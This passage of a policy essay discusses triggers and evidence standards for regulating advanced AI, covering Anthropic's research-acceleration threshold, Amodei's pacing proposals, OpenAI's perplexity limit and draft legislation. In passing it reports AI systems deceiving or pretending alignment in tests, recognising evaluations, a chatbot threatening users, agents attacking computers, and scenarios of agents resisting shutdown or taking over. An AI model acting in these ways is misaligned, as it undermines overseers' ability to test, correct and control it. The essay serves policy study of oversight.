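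Critics also say that distant scenarios draw attention away from the harm AI does now, through fraud, biased decisions or lost jobs. The objection is strong when the two problems compete for the same resources. If a regulator has 50 inspectors and assigns 40 of them to superintelligence, only 10 are left to investigate problems such as an AI system that wrongly stops people's benefits. The objection is weaker when the same work helps with both. Inspectors who can find out why an AI system made a decision, and can make its owner change it, are useful against unfair treatment today and against gradual disempowerment later.

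Warnings of catastrophe can also be used to justify giving a few people more power. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes a cynical explanation for why company leaders emphasise the dangers of AI. They could persuade regulators to rely on them by presenting themselves as the only people who can solve the problem, and so gain more control over their own oversight. A government could likewise use the fear of losing control of AI to justify secrecy or a race to build superintelligence before its rivals.

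This is a good reason to examine who would gain power from a safeguard. Giving one company a monopoly on advanced AI would leave fewer developers who could make a mistake, but it would make that company's mistakes harder for anyone else to correct. Requiring companies to publish incident reports or admit outside inspectors carries less of this risk because it spreads information beyond the companies.

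### How much proof to demand

In September 2024, during the debate over a proposed AI law in California, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policy needs evidence that meets a high standard, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They recommended studying the marginal risk of AI, which is the risk it adds compared with existing technologies such as search engines, and called for more transparency and ways to detect danger early.

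One useful proposal for a disputed forecast is a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as AI gaining a particular ability or causing a demonstrated harm, with responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is can still agree on what to do if it occurs. Marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, is harder to apply to succession. Investigators can compare scams that use AI with scams that don't, but no earlier technology could have taken over a government's decisions.

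Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding proof before acting can prevent anyone from obtaining it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since opponents could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore see mostly favourable evidence.

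A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. If each launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to introduce process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut systems down. In February 2025, none of the seven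 jurisdictions they compared had fully enacted a duty to document shutdown procedures.

Casper and colleagues support their case with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers called for more research in order to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong here. Doctors could already count deaths from lung cancer in 1965, but no comparable record of machine succession exists. Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani and colleagues because five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties don't refute its argument.

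The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a register of capable models might help, and Casper and colleagues do not ask for a ban based on speculation. They differ mainly over timing. Bommasani and colleagues want more study of which models and which information a reporting rule should cover. Casper and colleagues would start with imperfect thresholds, since a mistake would mainly mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

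Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting rules, although they underestimate the drawbacks. Reports can leak trade secrets, and many reports of harmless incidents can give false reassurance. But waiting is worthwhile only if evidence arrives, and reporting rules help to produce it. An expensive and lasting ban requires much stronger grounds. Even a ban should not require conclusive proof, though, because conclusive proof of a successful takeover would come too late to use.

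### Wording the claim in a policy document

"AI could replace humanity, so government must prepare for a world run by machines" moves from an "if" to a "then" within one sentence. It also hides what would happen, how likely it is and why anyone believes it. A better version could run as follows, with an invented probability:

> By 31 December 2035, AI systems might hold final authority over the budgets, armed forces and largest AI computing centres of countries that together produce more than half of world output, with no human institution able to take it back. We put the probability of this between 0.5% and 10%. We have low confidence in this range because it rests mostly on judgement about how governments and future AI systems will behave. In October 2026, agents at one leading company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In July, agents had attacked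 another company's computers. No government is known to have given an AI system authority it could not withdraw. We would raise our estimate if agents kept running despite a determined attempt to stop them, and lower it if surprise shutdown exercises kept succeeding as models improved.

The statement includes the outcome, the evidence on both sides, the confidence and what would change it. Probability and confidence are separate. A forecaster can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and can give a candidate in an unfamiliar country's election the same 50% chance of winning with no confidence in that number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes this distinction and also defines probability words with numbers, so "likely" in its reports means a probability of at least 66%.

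The range of 0.5% to 10% includes the 5% threshold for the safeguard in the example, so two ministers could accept every sentence of the statement and still disagree about buying the safeguard. The document should also give the safeguard's cost, the share of the risk it is supposed to remove and the date for reviewing the decision.

### Measures that suit several forecasts

Ministers may agree on a policy measure even if they disagree about the forecast. The table shows how five measures fare under each of the three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe.

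| Measure | Dominance: the first developer gains overwhelming power | Extinction: humans lose control of superintelligence | Replacement: AI takes over many jobs and society carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making computer networks more secure | Rivals can steal less | Agents can seize fewer computers | Criminals break in less often |
| Outside tests and incident reports | Governments learn sooner who is ahead | Warnings arrive earlier | Customers learn which products fail |
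| Keeping officials who can overrule AI | A small group finds it harder to rule through AI | Gradual disempowerment slows down | Citizens can appeal against mistakes |
| Racing to build superintelligence first | Might prevent a rival's victory | Leaves less time to make AI safe | Spends money on an unlikely goal |
| A lasting ban on superintelligence | Fails if a rival cheats | Removes most of the risk if countries obey | Gives up some benefits for little safety |

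The first three measures help under every doctrine. Racing and a ban each make sense under one doctrine but could do harm under another, so choosing either requires much more confidence in a forecast. According to Amadori and colleagues, even supporters of the dominance doctrine expect staying ahead to improve the odds of a good result, not guarantee one.

Ordinary benefits also lower the probability of machine succession at which a safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard that costs 1 also prevents 0.8 units of harm from everyday crime, its net cost is 0.2 and the threshold falls from 5% to 1%. If it prevents more than 1 unit, it is worth buying even for someone certain that machine succession will never happen.

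Such measures may still be too weak. Secure networks can't stop a parliament from choosing to hand over its authority, and officials who can overrule AI systems may stop doing so. Someone who thinks succession is more likely than not will want much stronger measures, and will have to persuade people who don't share that forecast to accept the drawbacks.

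## Writing rules that take effect as evidence arrives

An if-then commitment is a promise to act if a particular warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, describes the form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) includes the demanding part, that developers will delay using the model if they need to.

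A sceptic can sign such a promise because they expect it to cost little. If the safeguards would cost $10 billion, someone who gives the warning sign a 1% chance of appearing expects to pay $100 million. Someone who gives it a 60% chance expects to pay $6 billion, but can also sign because they expect to need the safeguards.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule or safeguard into force. "We will slow down if AI starts doing our research" is too vague to be one, because it leaves six things undecided:

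1. the measure, such as the share of research tasks that agents complete without help;
2. the measurer, who could be the company, an outside evaluator or a regulator;
3. the lead time, or how far below the dangerous level the trigger sits;
4. the response, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it has happened;
5. the enforcer, and the penalty for ignoring the trigger;
6. the exit, meaning the evidence that would lift the restrictions.

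The lead time depends on how long the response takes to prepare. If a safeguard takes six months to build and AI's time horizon doubles every three and a half months, the horizon will more than triple in the meantime (2^(6/3.5) ≈ 3.3), so the trigger has to be set at about 30% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time were seven months, a trigger at about 55% would be early enough.

Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from 2023, had a safety margin for this purpose. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. Better tests are worth some delay, but at the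 faster pace a model's time horizon could more than triple in the six months between rounds.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The best-documented trigger for research automation is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), voluntary rules that the company rewrote in February. A model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified overall progress, which is harder to double because experiments still need computers and time.

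Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the later wording. A company can reach the threshold with a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It can also do so by doubling its pace of progress, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them.

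| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but finds this increasingly hard to rule out |
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it may "imminently meet" the threshold |
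| 5 November | METR calculates a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It determines that the company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The factor of 1.97 shows a weakness of any sharp threshold. It is 1.5% below the threshold, but METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration in October ran from 1.3 to 3, so no available measurement could have shown which side the company was on. Zinner reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned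 towards thinking it had not. But thezvi quotes a November statement by Ajeya Cotra of METR that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

### What followed

Crossing the line did not require Anthropic to slow down. The response set out in the policy is to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment systematically, improve the search for weaknesses in the company's safeguards, and publish risk reports. Anthropic had completed some of this before the determination. It had launched the security projects by April, and it met its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

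The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal its models, that its own employees could not misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem, but the policy's most demanding if-then rule still does not bind any developer.

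In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Twenty days later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced several measures, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* lists:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve future models.
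- The first large stage of training for the next model moves from November to January, and later if safety work has not progressed enough.
- The company has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one.

Staff moved to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and denied that any incident had caused it. The measures are substantial, but outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold caused them, because the policy did not require them and Amodei said they were voluntary.

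### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting periods

Amodei (2026) had made the general case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and international coordination that includes China.

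The essay also describes a checkpoint system, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. When a model reached a certain capability, this would trigger a requirement for evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could advance or release it. Amodei also considered limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies could get around these more easily than they could get around tests of behaviour. That judgement is open to question, because models increasingly recognise tests and a data centre's power use is hard to hide.

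In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned this into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a new model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

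The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows a fast process more than a slow one. If each generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If AI systems could build a successor in 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. When each generation helps build the next, the wait also limits the number of generations per year to 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90 days.

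Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days, while a 90-day wait would add about a year and a half. Häggström wants development to stop altogether. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, and considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

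The wording also leaves gaps. The company decides which models advance the frontier, so it could release many small updates, none of which advances it alone. Safety research is exempt, but a better tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning can also help make the next model more capable. An evaluator would have to check what the new model worked on during the wait.

Other critics ask who should hold the power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning it when he proposed to slow it down. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that only companies with large legal teams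 could cope with the rules. Both concerns are reasons to have one body measure, another impose the response, and a court review that response.

### OpenAI's limit and its measure

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that developers should limit how far superintelligence surpasses human intelligence and adjust the limit over time. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI proposes that the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

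OpenAI's main measure for the thresholds is perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by the word that actually follows:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that appeared. Suppose it gave four words 50%, 25%, 10% and 80%. Their product is 1%, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time among 3.2 equally likely words. Lower numbers are better, and a perfect prediction gives 1.

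The measure has advantages for a trigger. Developers can take it during the first stage of training, before a model has any tools to act with, and they can often predict it from the amount of computing power. It also improves smoothly, whereas a model either solves a hard problem or does not. But it has several weaknesses:

- Models cut text into pieces of different sizes. If one model divides a passage into four pieces and another into two, and both give the whole passage a 1% probability, their perplexities are 3.2 and 10. Regulators would have to calculate it per character.
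- A model that has already seen the test text predicts it too well, so an evaluator needs fresh, secret text.
- Later training, better tools and more time to think can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- A company could train mostly on code and mathematics, and get a strong researcher that scores badly on ordinary prose.

Comparing models with people is even harder, because language models already predict the next word much better than people do. "Smarter than people by a certain amount" therefore has no obvious equivalent in perplexity. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and its essay gives no number for the first threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

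A limit on intelligence would do most to prevent takeover by a system that outwits everyone. It would do less against gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems no smarter than officials and workers could still replace them by being cheaper and faster. OpenAI has at least decided to publish its perplexity over time, which outsiders can use, despite the commercial sensitivity.

### Laws and bills

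The main argument for putting triggers into law is that a company's promises lapse when it changes its mind. Existing public rules mostly require companies to write their own rules.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish their own thresholds and safeguards, follow them, and report serious safety incidents | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
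| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define levels of risk in advance, estimate when models will reach them, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025; fines became possible in August 2026 |
| Three US bills on chips (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security) | Tighten control over exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Amodei was urging Congress to pass them at the end of November |
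| Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill | Admit outside evaluators, under conditions that safety advocates consider weak | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

SB 53 applies to the largest developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, so publicity probably deters violations more than the fine does. The law also lets each developer set its own thresholds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy, and infers that a company may submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Even so, employees and journalists can hold a company to a threshold it has published.

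The European code names loss of control as one of the risks that developers must assess. It also requires them to forecast when a model will reach the next level, which is unusual for a rule. Someone can later compare the forecast with what happened, which would expose a company that always predicts that the next level is years away.

In the United States, the sharpest dispute is over how much the government must prove to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, it could do so only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

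Requiring a danger to be "imminent" conflicts with the need for lead time. A model with a 5% chance of helping its successors escape control in two years would be extremely dangerous, but no court could call the danger imminent. But a government that needed no proof could block a model on a hunch, or to punish a company it disliked. A law could address both problems by requiring stronger evidence for longer delays. Reasonable suspicion might justify a 30-day delay, and the government would need stronger evidence each time it extended the delay.

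Amodei has moved towards stricter rules during the year. In June he wanted mandatory tests for automated research, loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, but in his November essay he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed. He added that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi strongly agrees with both points but doubts that required audits would constrain companies, since the large ones already test their models and a reluctant one could write a report that reveals little.

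### Who sees the evidence

How well a trigger works depends on the evidence available to the people who judge whether it has been met. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared much more with METR than METR had expected, including scores for three internal models stronger than any public one. But the company kept forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment, and its determination of 10 November rests partly on such forecasts. The public therefore knows that Anthropic expects to double its pace, but not which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

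Because METR, an outside reviewer, had read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it could tell readers that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic's policy requires at least one disinterested outside review at this threshold. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its public mission, has approved the reviewers and can request reviews. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so this protection depends on their goodwill.

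Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, announced in November that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stands relative to its policy. ETV Bharat printed his statement.

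Apollo Research has called on companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. This figure would make a good trigger, because a company can publish the share of work that agents do without revealing how they do it. OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks is a first example. But each company now chooses its own tasks and definition of success, so nobody can compare or add up the companies' figures.

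### How triggers fail

A test stops working as a trigger once every new model passes it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a rule that took effect at a time horizon of 100 hours could not be applied with today's tasks. Whoever writes a rule should choose its next measure while the current one still separates strong models from weak ones.

Companies may also change their thresholds as they approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment that a careful person would have written in 2020, to pause development if AI shows apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done all or nearly all of this, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to in 2020. This assumes that the promise would have been a good one. People have since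 learned that a model can lie in a test without being able to do much harm, which is a legitimate reason to revise a threshold.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two. In February 2026 it replaced both with the doubling of progress, two weeks after writing that ruling out the old threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. The new threshold is clearer, and Anthropic declared that it had met it, but readers can't tell whether the old one would have been met. A company could settle this by applying the old wording alongside the new for a year and publishing both results.

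METR let companies leave its Frontier Risk Report without an announcement. That was a reasonable concession in a voluntary study, but it would defeat a rule that takes effect when a review finds a risk, because a company could avoid a bad result by leaving. Such a rule has to treat a refusal to be reviewed as if the review had found the risk.

Competition puts pressure on every part of a trigger. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. While Anthropic waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and complains that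 it makes such decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow.

An agreement among the companies would relieve that pressure, but competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei therefore wants governments to help the companies negotiate and to grant limited safety exemptions from that law. A law that imposed the same trigger on everyone would not require competitors to agree, though it would take longer.

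Rivals abroad are the hardest case for these rules. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers did not wait and otherwise kept pace, two to four waits of 90 days would use up that lead, as would 13 to 26 waits of 14 days. thezvi thinks the lead is larger.

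Amodei wants to extend the lead through tighter chip export controls. His framework for international agreements starts with bans on uses such as biological weapons, then moves to safety tests, and then to limits on self-improvement and on the overall pace. The bans and tests are easier to agree on, because a country could gain far more by secretly breaking a limit on pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. American regulators could then learn which measurements work before they ask another country to accept them.

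### A trigger for research automation

The following draft is for a national law. All its numbers are open to dispute.

> Every three months, an evaluator appointed and paid by the government answers two questions about each company that trains frontier systems. Over the past six months, have the company's best models, including unreleased ones, improved at least 1.5 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025? Can AI agents complete, without help, at least half of a random sample of 100 research tasks that each took the company's staff two to five working days last quarter? One "yes" starts stage one within a week. The company must then record everything AI systems do to build new models, show the evaluator the records, and wait 30 days before using each new model for capability research. Two "yes" answers start stage two, which extends the wait to 90 days and bars the company from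 starting a larger training run until its staff have found and stopped planted rogue agents in three surprise exercises. Refusing the evaluator access counts as two "yes" answers. A regulator enforces both stages with fines of up to 5% of yearly revenue. The company can appeal to a court, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Stage one ends once both answers have been "no" for two quarters in a row. The law lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it.

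The first threshold is 1.5 instead of 2 because measurements of progress are rough. The table shows how often the first question would get a "yes" if 95% of estimates fell within a factor of 1.5 of the true pace.

| True pace | Threshold of 1.5 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 14% | under 1% |
| 2 times the old pace | 92% | 50% |

A threshold set exactly at the level people worry about fails to detect that level half the time. The lower threshold detects it more than nine times in ten but also produces more false alarms.

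A false alarm could occur if a company opens a huge data centre and its models improve 1.6 times as fast for six months, although AI does little of the research. The answer to the first question would be "yes" and the answer to the second "no". The company would have to keep records and hold back each new model for 30 days, but its older models could carry on with the research during that time. These requirements would end after two quieter quarters. Anthropic's own threshold would have excluded this case, because it requires automation to be a plausible cause of the faster pace. The draft deliberately leaves out the cause, because Anthropic redacted evidence about causes most heavily and a dispute over that evidence could delay the response for months. The resulting false alarms are tolerable because the first-stage requirements are light.

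An evaluator with METR's access would probably have answered "yes" to the first question in about April 2026, because Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That was about seven months before the company made its own determination.

The missed alarm exposes a worse fault. As agents improve, the tasks left to people get harder, so the answer to the second question might never be "yes". Suppose a company completes 1,000 research tasks of this length in a quarter. Agents do 900, and staff do the 100 that are hardest for agents, of which agents could have done 20. The evaluator samples only the staff's tasks, finds a success rate of 20% and answers "no", although agents could have done 92% of the work. The evaluator should sample from all the research the company completed, whether people or agents did it, and estimate how long each task would have taken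 a person.

The timing also needs fixing. Anthropic's voluntary wait would allow up to six generations of self-improving models between two quarterly checks. A permanent 30-day wait for every new frontier model, regardless of the answers, would reduce that maximum to three. It would also delay frontier models every year even if no alarm was ever triggered, so a sceptic who signed because the promise seemed to require almost no sacrifice would have to reconsider.

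Neither fix helps with a company in a country without such a law. Outsiders would have to judge its progress from its public models, and Anthropic's public models alone did not clearly show the acceleration that METR found inside the company.
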